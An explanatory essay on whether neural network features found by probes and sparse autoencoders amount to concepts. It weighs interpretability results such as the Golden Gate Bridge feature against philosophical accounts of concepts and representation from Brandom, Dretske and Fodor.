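# Whether Neural Network Features Are Concepts

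## Features, probes and what it means to possess a concept

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what neural networks learn and how they turn inputs into outputs. Much of this work involves looking for features, which are patterns inside a network that respond to a recognisable property of the input, such as a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge, a bug in code or a plural noun. Interpretability researchers often call these patterns concepts. Philosophers and psychologists use the same word for the building blocks of thought, and many of them hold that having a concept requires much more than responding when the relevant thing is present.

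The two uses are easy to confuse because the technical definitions already mention concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, defines a concept as "a distinct, reusable unit of information or knowledge" that one can identify across contexts. It defines a feature as a geometric structure inside a network whose activation predicts the presence of some concept and causally affects that concept's expression. Under these definitions, finding a feature already implies a concept, so the philosophical question needs a description of features that doesn't use the word "concept".

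### Activations, directions and superposition

A large language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, the model computes a list of numbers for every token, called the token's activations. A list of d numbers is a vector, or a point in a d-dimensional space, which researchers call activation space. In a transformer, the dominant design for language models, researchers most often study the residual stream, a running total to which each layer adds its output.

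In the simplest case a feature is a direction in this space, a vector φ of length 1. To measure how strongly the feature is active in an activation vector h, one takes the dot product φ · h: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks store properties in this way, so that an activation vector is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions:

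h ≈ α₁φ₁ + α₂φ₂ + α₃φ₃ + …

where each α is the strength of one feature on the current input. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version, on which some properties have directions of their own, and substantial evidence against a universal one. Some properties lie along curved surfaces, for instance, and a single direction describes those badly.

It would be convenient if each neuron, a single coordinate in the list, carried one feature. In language models that seems to be rare, and one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A possible reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by letting their directions overlap. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, produced the effect in very small networks. Each network squeezed a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h = Wx and then tried to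 recover the original list as

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

where W is a table of learned weights, Wᵀ is the same table transposed, b is a list of learned offsets, and ReLU replaces every negative number with zero.

If a network must represent three equally important and equally rare features in two dimensions, the best arrangement is an equilateral triangle, with three arrows of length 1 set 120 degrees apart. The dot product of any two arrows is cos 120°, or −½. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, and the offsets are zero, then h is the first arrow, and the readings along the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, leaving the correct values 1, 0, 0. If the first two features are active together, the readings are ½, ½ and −1, so the network recovers the correct pair at half strength. If all three are active, the arrows cancel and every reading is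 0.

Superposition, or storing more features than a network has dimensions, helps only when features seldom occur together. It also depends on the ReLU, since a purely linear network never gains from it. The networks that Elhage and colleagues trained kept only the most important features when features were common, and superposition appeared as features became rarer. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, which keeps the overlap between any two features small.

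It is still a hypothesis that superposition explains why some neurons in full-sized language models respond to several unrelated things. Neurons can do this even in networks that have enough neurons to give each feature its own.

### Finding, naming and testing features

A probe starts from a property that the researcher has chosen, such as positive sentiment. The researcher collects inputs with and without the property, records the network's activations on each, and trains a small classifier to tell them apart. A linear probe has the form

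ŷ = g(Wh + b)

where ŷ is the prediction, W and b are learned, and g converts the raw score into a probability. For a yes-or-no property W has a single row, and that row is itself a direction in activation space. High accuracy shows that the information is there for a simple reader to extract. It does not show that the network ever uses it, and a flexible enough probe may be working the property out for itself. To guard against that, researchers train the same probe on randomly assigned labels and subtract its accuracy on those from its accuracy on the real ones.

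A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no property in advance. It is a second, auxiliary network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model from the company Anthropic. For an activation vector x, the SAE first computes how active each feature i is, and then rebuilds the vector:

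fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + cᵢ)

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here eᵢ is the direction along which the SAE reads feature i, dᵢ is the direction it writes back, and cᵢ and b are offsets. Training adjusts all of these to make the following quantity small, on average, over many activation vectors:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the real vector and the rebuilt one. The second is the sparsity penalty, which adds an amount for each active feature proportional to its strength and scaled by λ. Without the penalty, the SAE could copy the activations, since its dictionary has many more entries than the vector has numbers. The penalty includes the factor ‖dᵢ‖, the length of the written direction, because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty without becoming sparser by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match.

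The largest of the three dictionaries had about 34 million entries. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a given token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the model's activations. This description is compact but leaves out a fair amount. Researchers also disagree about how much the directions reflect the network and how much they reflect the SAE.

Training produces a set of numbered units without names. To label one, a researcher or another language model reads the passages that activate it most and writes a short description of what they share. Unit 31,164,353 in the largest dictionary was labeled "Golden Gate Bridge" because nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to that bridge. Templeton and colleagues then had a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, grade about a thousand activations for how well the text fitted the label. The text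 fitted well where activations were strong, but weak activations extended to other San Francisco landmarks and similar bridges.

These grades measure specificity, meaning whether the bridge is there when the feature fires. Sensitivity, meaning whether the feature fires whenever the bridge is there, proved much harder to measure because nobody has an unbiased sample of all the texts a label should cover. A label is therefore a guess based on a feature's best cases, and *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) treats the relation between SAE features and human concepts as an open question.

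A feature's label describes what activates it. To find out what the feature does, researchers intervene on it. In steering, they add a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations while the network runs (h becomes h + αv, for a direction v and a chosen strength α), or hold the feature at a fixed value. When researchers held the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature at ten times its normal maximum, Claude 3 Sonnet began to describe itself as the bridge. This is evidence that the direction influences behaviour, but the change may occur through pathways that the network does not normally use.

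In ablation, the researcher sets a feature to zero, or subtracts from h its component along a probe's direction, and measures how the output changes. If the output gets worse, the network was relying on something the researcher removed. If nothing changes, the network may still have been using the information, because other components can carry a second copy.

### What concepts are

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) introduces concepts as the building blocks of thoughts. In its example, Sue believes that Dave is taller than Cathy and that Cathy is taller than Ben, and concludes that Dave is taller than Ben. Her beliefs have parts, which philosophers write in capitals: DAVE, CATHY, BEN, TALLER. Her inference depends on the same TALLER occurring in both of her starting beliefs. A concept, then, is something that occurs in many thoughts, makes the same contribution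 to each and is used in reasoning.

Comparing features with concepts is complicated by the ambiguity of the word "feature". *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) uses it for neurons, directions, SAE dictionary entries and the nodes of circuits (sets of components that together cause a given behaviour). These are all inside the network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) identifies a worse ambiguity. Researchers also use the word for the property in the world, so "the bridge feature" may mean a direction or the bridge itself. Philosophers call the internal item a vehicle and what it stands for its content. Anyone who explains a network's behaviour by its features is already making the substantial claim that certain directions are vehicles with content.

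There is also a long dispute about what kind of thing a concept is, and the criteria a feature must meet to count as one depend on the answer.

The default view in cognitive science is that concepts are mental representations, word-like items inside the thinker. Its defenders argue that only a stock of recombinable parts explains how people can think an unlimited number of thoughts, and how a physical process can also be a rational one. If they are right, a feature could literally be a concept. Testing this would mean finding out whether the network builds larger structures out of the feature, and whether those structures drive its reasoning because of the parts they contain. The philosopher Daniel Dennett challenged the default view by pointing out that it can make perfect sense to say a chess program thinks it good to get its queen out early, even though nothing in the program represents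 that rule. By the same reasoning, failing to find a feature for some thought does not prove that the model lacks that thought.

Others hold that concepts are abilities. Having the concept CAT might amount to being able to tell cats from other things and draw certain inferences about them. Michael Dummett argued that inner items such as images or symbols do not explain what having a concept is, because one still has to say what makes them stand for cats. On this view, no feature could be a concept, since a direction in activation space is not an ability. Whether a model has a concept would depend on what the whole model can sort and infer, and a feature would matter only as part of the explanation of how it does so. Critics answer that the abilities themselves need explaining, and that representations are the best explanation available. A feature with a known causal role would be a candidate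 for such a representation.

On the third view, concepts are abstract objects, usually senses in the tradition of Gottlob Frege. A sense is a way of presenting something. "George Orwell" and "Eric Blair" name the same man, yet many people would learn something from being told that Orwell was Blair, while nobody would from being told that Orwell was Orwell. Christopher Peacocke bases a test on this difference, in which two concepts are distinct if swapping one for the other can turn an uninformative thought into an informative one. A feature cannot be a sense, but it might be the internal state by which a system grasps one, which raises the question of which sense it is. A direction that responded equally to "Orwell" and "Blair" would track the man without separating the two concepts. The view's weak point is the word "grasp", which critics regard as a metaphor that still needs explaining.

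The three positions can be combined, for example by sorting mental representations according to the senses they express. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy frames most of its questions about concepts in terms of representations and leaves readers who hold other views to translate. The same approach works for neural networks. Asking whether a model has the concept BRIDGE can mean asking whether it contains a certain representation, has a certain ability or grasps a certain meaning, and much of the evidence bears on all three questions.

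### Concepts and conceptions

People who share a concept can believe very different things about what it stands for. Rey (2010), in *Concepts versus conceptions (again)*, calls these beliefs a person's conception. An engineer may know the load on the Golden Gate Bridge's cables, while a tourist thinks its towers contain gold. Their conceptions differ and the tourist's is wrong, but the engineer can correct the tourist only because they are both thinking about the same bridge.

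Factual mistakes about bridges do not show that a model lacks the concept BRIDGE, and many correct associations do not show that it has the concept. The steered Claude wrote of its orange colour and its sweeping suspension cables, which is good evidence about the information the model links to the bridge, something like a conception. The line between having a concept and having a conception is blurred. If someone thought bridges were a kind of soup, we would doubt that she had the concept at all, and theories that build inferences into concepts will draw the line in a different place from theories that do not.

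### Conditions on having a concept, and what hangs on them

The chapter *Concepts* (2023), in the book *Cognitive Ontology*, describes concepts as kinds identified partly by their history and partly by what the thinker can discriminate and infer. Philosophers and psychologists have proposed conditions that draw on both. A concept must represent something, so that the thinker can apply it wrongly as well as rightly. The thinker must be able to recombine it with other concepts. Under Gareth Evans's generality constraint, anyone who can think that a is F can also think that a is G, for every property G they can conceive of. The thinker must also be able to use the concept when nothing in front of them prompts it, and to draw inferences with it. Many theorists expect a concept to work across different forms of input, so that the same concept BRIDGE applies to the written word, the spoken word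 and the photograph. Psychologists expect it to account for how people sort things, including their sense that some members of a category are better examples than others. There must also be a thinker who has the concept, and it is far from obvious that there is one in the case of a chatbot. A feature must first exist in the network itself, since a direction that exists only in an SAE cannot be one of the network's concepts. *The end of radical concept nativism* (2025) argues that possessing a concept is a matter of degree.

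Claims that a model understands something often depend on these conditions, stated or not. Beckmann and Queloz hold that features give a model conceptual understanding, and that its understanding of facts and general principles builds on this. A weakness in the claim about concepts would therefore also weaken the claims about facts and principles.

Behavioural tests can also be less conclusive for models than for people. We credit a person with the concept HAIKU after they correctly answer a question or two, such as what a haiku is. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a few good questions are enough because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of structured ways, which those questions can rule out. A model may misunderstand a concept in ways that no human does, in which case the same answers are much weaker evidence that it has the concept. Examining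 the model's internals could provide further evidence, but finding a "haiku" feature helps only if having the feature is at least part of having the concept.

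## Why detecting a property may fall short of having a concept of it

An old argument in philosophy suggests that a "haiku" feature could fire on every haiku and still fall short of the concept HAIKU. Philosophers first aimed it at gauges and talking birds, but it carries over to features with little change:

1. What makes something a "haiku" feature is that haiku make it fire.
2. Thermostats, photocells and trained parrots also respond reliably to particular properties.
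3. Thermostats, photocells and trained parrots have no concepts of those properties.
4. So reliable firing does not make a feature a concept.

In this argument, a detector is any state that reliably occurs when a property is present. The first premise fits how researchers label SAE features and train probes.

Even if detecting a property is not enough for having a concept of it, a feature might do more than detect. The conclusion that features are not concepts therefore needs a further premise, that features do nothing relevant apart from firing. That premise is a claim about how networks work, and experiments could show it to be false.

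### Brandom's parrot and the "grivey" wand

The best-known version of the argument is in the philosopher Robert Brandom's *Semantic Inferentialism and Logical Expressivism*, which builds on Wilfrid Sellars. A thermostat turns on the furnace when the temperature drops to 60 degrees, and a trained parrot says "That's red" when it sees red things. Both sort their surroundings into kinds, but so does a lump of iron, which rusts in some environments and not in others. If sorting were enough for having a concept, nearly everything would have concepts.

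Brandom thinks the parrot does not make inferences. It does not treat "That's red" as ruling out "That's green", following from "That's scarlet" or implying "That's coloured". For Brandom, to have the concept RED is to know, in practice, what follows from calling something red and what would justify doing so. So nobody can have only one concept, because having any concept means knowing how it bears on others.

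In *How Analytic Philosophy Has Failed Cognitive Science*, Brandom (2008) argues that even a perfect detector can lack the concept, so better detection alone would not give it to the parrot. He imagines a wand whose light goes on if and only if the thing it points at is "grivey". You point it at things and find that cats and doorknobs are grivey, while dogs and windowshades are not. You can now apply the word without ever making a mistake, but you still have no idea what you are calling these things. Brandom compares this to clearing an attic in which every box has a red, yellow or green sticker. The stickers sort the boxes, but they become informative only when you learn that red means throw it out and green means keep it.

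Unlike the wand, networks learn their features, and later layers can build complicated features out of simpler ones. Brandom thinks that neither learning labels nor combining them turns them into descriptions. A system that learns to detect arbitrary combinations of properties has only mastered compound labels. For a label to become a description, something must follow from applying it.

He lets people call labels concepts if they want to, and mentions computer programs and parts of our brains as things they might have in mind. But he says they may not then treat those labels as if they had the consequences of full descriptions. This is a reasonable warning for interpretability. Calling a direction a "deception" concept is harmless if it means that the direction fires on deceptive text, but it is easy to go from there to claiming that the model understands what deception is.

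### What Dretske adds to a gauge

Fred Dretske's account starts from the gauges themselves. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, defines the information in a signal as follows. A signal r carries the information that s is F when

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

where k is whatever the receiver already knows. The fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank if, given the reading, there is certain to be some. The dependence must also be lawful, so a coincidence does not count, however long it lasts.

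Dretske required a probability of 1 partly so that information would not be lost when it is copied from one signal to another. Suppose a feature in one layer makes it 91% probable that the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, and a feature in a later layer makes it 91% probable that the first feature is active. If the later feature depends on the text only through the first, the probability that the text mentions the bridge, given the later feature, can fall to about 83% (0.91 × 0.91). Real features seldom meet Dretske's strict standard. For instance, when the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is only weakly active, the text may be about a different bridge.

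Meeting the condition for carrying information would only make a feature comparable to a fuel gauge. Dretske says that voltmeters, thermometers and radios carry information in this sense, and that we differ from them in how we process and use it.

Having a concept of a property differs from detecting it partly because having a concept involves discarding other information. A photograph of an apple carries the information that it is an apple, along with its colour, its size and what lies next to it. The thought "that is an apple" leaves out the rest. Similarly, to recognise the letter A, a program must discard the size and slant of each example and produce one kind of internal state for all of them, rather than pass on everything it receives.

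To be a concept, the state also needs a role that it can fail to perform. When a child who has learned what birds are calls an aeroplane a bird, the aeroplane has triggered a structure that developed to respond to birds, and the child has a false belief. A state that only carries information cannot be false in this way, because it can carry the information that s is F only if s is F. The next section discusses how a state inside a network could acquire such a role.

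Dretske also asks why a child who has learned WATER has not learned OXYGEN instead, given that every sample of water contains oxygen. He answers that you can test the child with rust or air, which also contain oxygen. If the child doesn't respond to them, the child was never responding to the oxygen in water. The same test applies to features, whose labels often come from examples in which several properties occur together.

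Brandom and Dretske therefore agree that the thermostat has no concept of temperature, but disagree about what a detector would need to have one. For Dretske, the right kind of learning can turn a detector into a simple concept, and he doesn't also require the learner to draw inferences with it. For Brandom, learning by itself makes no difference. Neural networks learn their features through training, so whether training alone could make those features concepts depends on who is right.

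### A perfect detector with one response

Suppose a unit in a language model outputs 1 whenever the text mentions the Golden Gate Bridge, in any language or paraphrase, and 0 otherwise. When it outputs 1, it adds a fixed vector to the residual stream, which only makes the word "fog" slightly more probable. No other component uses the unit's output.

This unit would do very well on the usual tests. Its label would fit every activation. Ablating it would make "fog" less common after mentions of the bridge, and steering it upwards would make "fog" more common, so it has a causal role. Yet it seems strange to say that this unit gives the model the concept GOLDEN GATE BRIDGE.

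Brandom would call the unit's response a label, but his own example makes the reason less obvious than it first seems. The red stickers in the attic became informative because they had a practical consequence, which was that the box should be thrown out. The unit's response has a practical consequence too, since it makes the model more likely to say "fog", and a thermostat's response turns on a furnace. The difference must be that the person in the attic can combine the sticker with other things she knows. If a box is going out, she needn't find a shelf for it, unless it's the one her sister asked about. The unit makes "fog" more likely in the same way whether the user wants to know the bridge's length, asks which state it is in, or is writing a poem about Lisbon that mentions the bridge once.

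It is harder to tell what Dretske would say about the unit. It ignores differences in wording and language, and if it developed in training because it responded to the bridge, it may have the right kind of history. Dretske describes learning BIRD as recoding varied experiences into a form that can produce a "consistent, univocal response", and he traces a concept's content primarily to what the structure learned to respond to and only secondarily to the output it produces. On that description the unit comes close to being a simple concept. But he also says that beliefs guide behaviour in association with desires, purposes and fears. A state that promotes "fog" regardless of the task doesn't do this, so the unit may have the content of a concept without being able to guide behaviour as a belief does.

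The example also suggests a better experiment. Researchers could hold the feature active while changing the question, then check whether its effect changes to suit the question or stays the same, as a fixed response would.

### What a feature unifies

Beckmann and Queloz give the best reason to think that features in real models do more than detect a property. A language model's training text refers to the Golden Gate Bridge by name, as San Francisco's most famous landmark, as an orange bridge across a strait, and in many languages. These passages may share no words. Since similar text tends to follow them, the model predicts better if it treats them alike, so training pushes it towards one internal state that all of them activate. The philosopher Ruth Millikan calls this same-tracking, which means identifying something as the same thing across different encounters. Beckmann and Queloz regard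 same-tracking as a core function of human concepts, and they credit a model with conceptual understanding when its features perform it.

One reported "eye" feature responds to descriptions of eyes in several languages, to the colon in a typed smiley face and to lines of code that draw eyes on a screen. A thermostat responds only to temperature, a physical property that cold rooms share, whereas a colon and a paragraph about eyelashes have very little in common except what they depict.

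All of this concerns what goes into the feature, so Brandom's remark about compound labels applies, since a wand is still a wand however sophisticated it is. But Beckmann and Queloz's second argument concerns what comes out. Training changes the network only in ways that improve its predictions. If telling the Golden Gate Bridge from the Brooklyn Bridge never improved a prediction, the model would never learn to tell them apart. So the inputs a feature groups together depend on the consequences of grouping them.

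If they are right, the first premise of the detector objection rests on confusing how researchers find a feature with what the feature is. Features have consequences, which explain why they fire when they do. But it matters what those consequences are. Training would also favour the "fog" unit if "fog" was more common in text about the bridge. The pressure to predict well guarantees that a learned distinction is useful for something, but producing one fixed response is enough to make it useful.

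Beckmann and Queloz anticipate a related doubt, that a feature may correlate with the bridge without being about it. Any system that learns to predict data from a complicated source will develop internal variables that correlate with the variables in that source. They answer with a stricter standard from recent work on representation, which requires that the feature help cause the model's behaviour concerning the bridge and that the network use it in a way that explains the model's success. They take the steering experiment on Claude 3 Sonnet as evidence of the causal role.

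That may be enough for representation, but a thermostat with a metal strip that bends with the temperature would meet that standard too. The strip controls the furnace, and the room stays warm because the strip tracks temperature. The variety of the steering effects is more interesting. The model described itself as the bridge and also brought conversations on other topics back to it. The direction evidently affects much more processing than the "fog" unit does, at least under such strong steering. Beckmann and Queloz claim only a functional analogue of conceptual understanding, and only on some theories of concepts.

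### Fodor's concepts without inference

Someone who thinks features are concepts might prefer to reject Brandom's requirement altogether, as Jerry Fodor did. Fodor's *Having Concepts* argues against the idea that having a concept consists in being able to sort things, draw inferences, or both. If every inference you would make about trees is part of having TREE, then no two people share the concept, since no two people believe exactly the same things about trees. If only some of the inferences count, then someone has to say which ones, and Fodor thinks nobody has found a principled way to do it.

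Fodor also denies that having a concept amounts to being able to sort the things it applies to from everything else. Nobody can pick out every dog, since some died long ago without a trace, so a sorting account can only require people to recognise good examples in favourable conditions. But these abilities do not combine the way concepts do. Fodor gives the example of an invented bird, the night-flying bluebird. Blue things are easiest to recognise in daylight, while things that fly at night are easiest to recognise at night. A person could be good at recognising both and very bad at recognising night-flying bluebirds, yet have no trouble thinking about them.

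His alternative is called informational atomism. Horsey (2006), in *The Content and Acquisition of Lexical Concepts*, divides it into two claims. The first is that the content of a concept consists entirely in a lawful relation between something in the mind and something in the world. The second is that the concepts single words express have no internal structure. On this view, DOG means dog because a symbol in the thinker's head is "locked" to the property of being a dog, regardless of how the connection works or what else the thinker believes about dogs.

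A lawful connection between a direction and a property may not be enough to make the direction a concept, even on Fodor's theory, which seems favorable to features. The curve of the thermostat's metal strip also has a lawful connection to temperature, and Fodor's theory is not supposed to imply that thermostats have concepts.

The strip is not a symbol. *Atomism Pluralism and Conceptual Content* (2020) describes the atomist view that having a concept means having a basic mental item with the right reference and a certain syntactic profile, which governs how it can combine with other items. Fodor says that to have DOG is to be able to think about dogs as such, and thoughts have concepts as their parts. A state that cannot be part of a thought is therefore not a concept, however firmly it is locked to a property. The atomist can deny that the "fog" unit is a concept for this reason, without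 appealing to inference.

Fodor seems to have thought that a mind could in principle have only one concept. *Lessons in Mentalese*, a Times Higher Education review of his work, objects that a mental symbol can mean a property only if it can combine with other symbols to form a complete thought, so a thinker with one concept must have others. If the reviewer is correct, atomists must agree with Brandom that a thinker cannot have just one concept, although they would require concepts to combine into thoughts rather than to be connected by inference.

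One can arrive at a similar requirement without atomism. Temple (2017), in *Answering Dreyfus's Challenge*, observes that Brandom defines concepts narrowly because he wants the definition to show what is distinctive about rationality. Temple draws instead on the philosopher Elisabeth Camp, for whom concepts are representations that a creature can recombine systematically and spontaneously. An animal without language could have concepts of this kind, but a thermostat could not. The third premise is therefore easier to defend than Brandom's explanation of it, because one can deny that the trained parrot has the concept RED without accepting that concepts require a practice of giving reasons.

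### Detection, separation and approximation

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and Lee, 2026) proposes a mathematical definition of learning a concept, based on how closely a feature matches the concept. It treats a human concept as a set C of points in a model's activation space, the points that people would group together. It compares C with the region θ in which some chosen group of SAE units are all active, and distinguishes three degrees of match.

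Detection requires θ to cover C, meaning μ(C \ θ) = 0, where μ(C \ θ) measures how much of the observed data falls in the part of C outside θ. Separation requires θ to cover C and nothing else in the observed data. Approximation requires θ to fit C tightly across the whole space, including regions with no data yet.

Suppose that 20 passages out of 1,000 mention the Golden Gate Bridge. A unit that fires on 400 passages, including those 20, detects the concept of the bridge. A unit that fires on all 1,000 also detects it, along with every other concept. A unit that fires on exactly the 20 separates the concept. But if the sample contained nothing similar to a passage about the red suspension bridge in Lisbon, that unit might still fire on such a passage, in which case it would not approximate the concept.

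The formal definitions of separation and approximation are looser than these descriptions. They require the chosen units to be on throughout C and all other units to be off outside C, but they allow the chosen units to be on outside C too. Zhang and colleagues explain separation as exclusive coverage, which is the stronger and better reading.

The scheme is useful because people ordinarily use "detects" so broadly. A thermostat that responds to cold and only to cold does better than the first grade. Approximation resembles Dretske's test for WATER in that both depend on how the system would respond to cases outside its training. A "dog" feature that really responds to barking might pick out dogs perfectly in a sample where only dogs bark, but fail on a barking seal.

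But a closer match does not answer the detector objection. The "grivey" wand matches its set in every possible case, and its owner still does not know what "grivey" means. All the grades compare the inputs that activate a unit with a set of examples, and none of them depends on what the network does next. The "fog" unit could reach the highest grade. Zhang and colleagues' experiments on SAEs trained with synthetic data concern when such matches are achievable, so they do not address this objection.

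Another difficulty, from Fodor's work, is that two different concepts can apply to exactly the same things. Triangles and closed three-sided figures are necessarily the same figures, yet someone could have the concept TRIANGLE without having TRILATERAL. If a system sorts shapes perfectly, testing it on more shapes will not show which of the two concepts it is using. Zhang and colleagues' sets contain activation vectors rather than shapes, so a language model could in principle separate text about triangles from text about trilaterals. But people would then have to decide which differences in wording mark different concepts and which are only different ways of expressing the same one. The framework takes those decisions as given, so it does not answer the objection, which was about what in the model could settle them.

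Most of what remains to be tested happens after a feature fires. Dretske's account requires the feature to have a role that it can fail to perform, so that firing on the wrong thing is a mistake. Fodor and Camp require it to combine with other features into larger contents. Camp also requires spontaneity, which means that the model can use the feature when nothing in the input prompts it. Brandom requires the model to draw appropriate conclusions from the feature together with whatever other information it has.

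## When a feature represents something and can get it wrong

Dretske thought a state that represents something must have a role it can fail to perform. Other philosophers have built theories of representation around the same idea. They want these theories to cover frogs as well as people, so they cannot assume that the system already understands anything. In their survey *The Philosophy of Language Models*, Millière and Buckner (2026) report that such theories have converged on two conditions.

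The information condition requires a state to carry information about whatever it represents. A feature meets this condition for the Golden Gate Bridge if mentions of the bridge reliably activate it. This is looser than Dretske's definition, since the feature can occasionally activate when the bridge isn't mentioned. The use condition requires the system to act on the information in a way that suits the thing represented. Changing the feature's activation should change the model's behaviour in a way that makes sense given what the feature is supposed to represent.

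Representing something is not enough for having a concept of it. Even the "fog" unit might meet both conditions, since it often makes sense to mention fog after that bridge.

Neither condition explains how a state could be mistaken. Suppose flies cause a state in a frog's brain that makes the frog snap, and bees sometimes cause it too. If the state represents whatever causes it, it represents flies-or-bees, and a frog that snaps at a bee has made no mistake. Any apparent error can be reinterpreted as correct in this way, because there is always a broader category that includes its cause.

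The usual solution, called teleosemantics, appeals to function. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but pumping is their function because it explains why animals have hearts. Similarly, the frog's state helped its ancestors survive by leading them to flies. The state's function is to respond to flies, so when a bee sets it off, it misrepresents the bee as a fly. Functions can also come from learning, and Millière and Buckner think this is the crucial case for language models, whose training keeps some internal states and changes others.

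A history of selection narrows down what a state represents, but it may leave more than one possibility. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models*, discusses the philosopher Nicholas Shea's point that frogs kept snapping at small black flying things because those things were flies, or nutritious, and not because they were black. A frog that catches a black speck of ash has therefore failed. It is harder to say whether the frog's state represents flies or food, since the flies its ancestors ate were also food. Language models raise a similar problem, because a model that reads only text encounters the bridge only through words about it.

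### Testing a probe for mistakes

*Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) turns these ideas into three criteria that researchers can test with probes: Information, Use and Misrepresentation. The criteria apply to parts of a network and do not require the network to be a thinker.

To meet Information, the activations h must allow a probe to predict some property Z of the input. The quantity of interest is the mutual information

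I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h)

where H(Z) is the uncertainty about the property before anyone looks at the activations, and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss (the penalty for its wrong or unsure predictions) is never lower than H(Z | h), so the loss gives a guaranteed minimum for the information. If half of the sentences have singular subjects, H(Z) is 1 bit. A probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits then shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about the subject's number.

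To test Use, the researcher alters the activations so that probes for Z become less certain, while probes for other properties give the same answers. If the network's output gets worse, the network was using the information about Z. The other properties must stay unchanged because a single activation vector carries information about many things. Harding's example is "The man with the children waves at us", with the verb hidden. If a researcher removes the information about which nouns are plural and the model stops preferring "waves" to "wave", the model may have relied on the number of the nouns. But the intervention may also have scrambled the information about grammatical structure, so that the model could no longer tell which noun was the subject.

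To test for misrepresentation, the researcher shifts the activations towards the values that probes classify as the true answer, again leaving other properties alone, and sees whether the output improves. Harding imagines that BERT, an early language model, classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical. A researcher suspects that BERT has represented "waltzes" as a verb. If so, shifting the activations towards "noun" should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical.

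In practice these tests are approximate. Nobody knows exactly how the later layers use the activations, so Harding's definitions require each intervention to work for every plausible probe, but researchers can try only a sample of probes. Harding accepts that representation is therefore a matter of degree.

Millière and Buckner describe a similar test for whether a model represents the subject of a sentence as singular or plural:

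1. Train a probe to read the subject's number from the activations.
2. Remove the information about number and check that the model gets worse at choosing between "is" and "are". Experiments have found this effect.
3. Find a sentence where the model makes a mistake, such as continuing "The key to the cabinets" with "are", and check whether the probe reads the activations as plural.
4. Shift the activations to singular, leaving other information intact, and check whether the model now says "is".

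If the error disappears, the model probably chose the wrong verb because its internal state was wrong about the subject.

Step 3 improves on Harding's definition. Suppose the probe had given singular and plural equal probability. Pushing the activations towards singular might still fix the verb, and Harding's definition would count this as correcting a misrepresentation, even though the activations lacked information about the subject's number rather than misrepresenting it.

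Millière and Buckner warn that these tests cannot by themselves show that a state is capable of being correct or incorrect. The researchers supplied the standard of correctness when they labelled each sentence by the number of its subject. The state might instead track the number of the nearest noun. "Plural" would then be correct for "The key to the cabinets", and the model's mistake would be using it to choose the verb. Changing the state to singular would correct the verb under either hypothesis. Testing more sentences could help distinguish the two, but, as in the flies-or-bees case, a stubborn critic could always combine them and say that the state represents the subject's number in easy sentences and the nearest noun's number in distracting ones.

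A state's function gives a reason to reject the critic's description. English verbs agree with their subjects, so training favoured states that tracked subjects. Predicting the next token is enough to give a state this function because grammatical number, unlike a bridge, is a property of text.

### The "Golden Gate Bridge" feature

The evidence that this feature carries information about the bridge is good but one-sided. Its strong activations are very specific to the bridge. Templeton and colleagues did only a basic check of sensitivity, finding that the feature was more active than any other on the opening sentence of Wikipedia's article about the bridge in several languages. Those sentences are about the easiest examples possible, so the check is little help in judging whether the feature also responds to passing mentions or indirect descriptions.

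The weak activations on other landmarks show why counting hits and misses cannot settle what counts as an error. Templeton and colleagues suggest several explanations. Activation strength might reflect the model's confidence that the bridge is present, in which case a weak activation on another San Francisco landmark is a low-confidence error. It might instead reflect how closely the text is related to the bridge, in which case the weak activation is correct. Or the SAE may have separated the network's features badly, in which case the error comes from the SAE. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing how the model uses weak activations.

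The best-known evidence that a model uses a feature is the steering experiment that made Claude 3 Sonnet describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Researchers labelled the feature from texts in which it was active, then steered it in a conversation where it would otherwise have been inactive. This strengthens the evidence, because the label could easily have failed to predict the result. But the experiment dates from 2024, and Claude 3 Sonnet is several generations behind current models.

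Extreme steering is weaker evidence about how the model normally uses the feature. Suppose a later unit computes ReLU(0.1a − 3), where a is the feature's activation, and a never goes above 10 on ordinary text. At 10 the unit outputs 0, because 1 − 3 is negative. Holding the feature at 100, ten times its maximum as in the experiment, raises the output to 7. Steering has switched on a unit that the feature never affects in normal operation, so the resulting behaviour would not be evidence of what the feature ordinarily does.

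The behaviour also fits the use condition poorly. A model that reads a text mentioning the Golden Gate Bridge should take the bridge into account, but it should hardly ever claim to be the bridge. In a better test, researchers would leave the feature at its natural strength and ask the model how long the bridge is or which strait it crosses. They would then remove the feature, confirm that other information had survived, and see whether the answers got worse.

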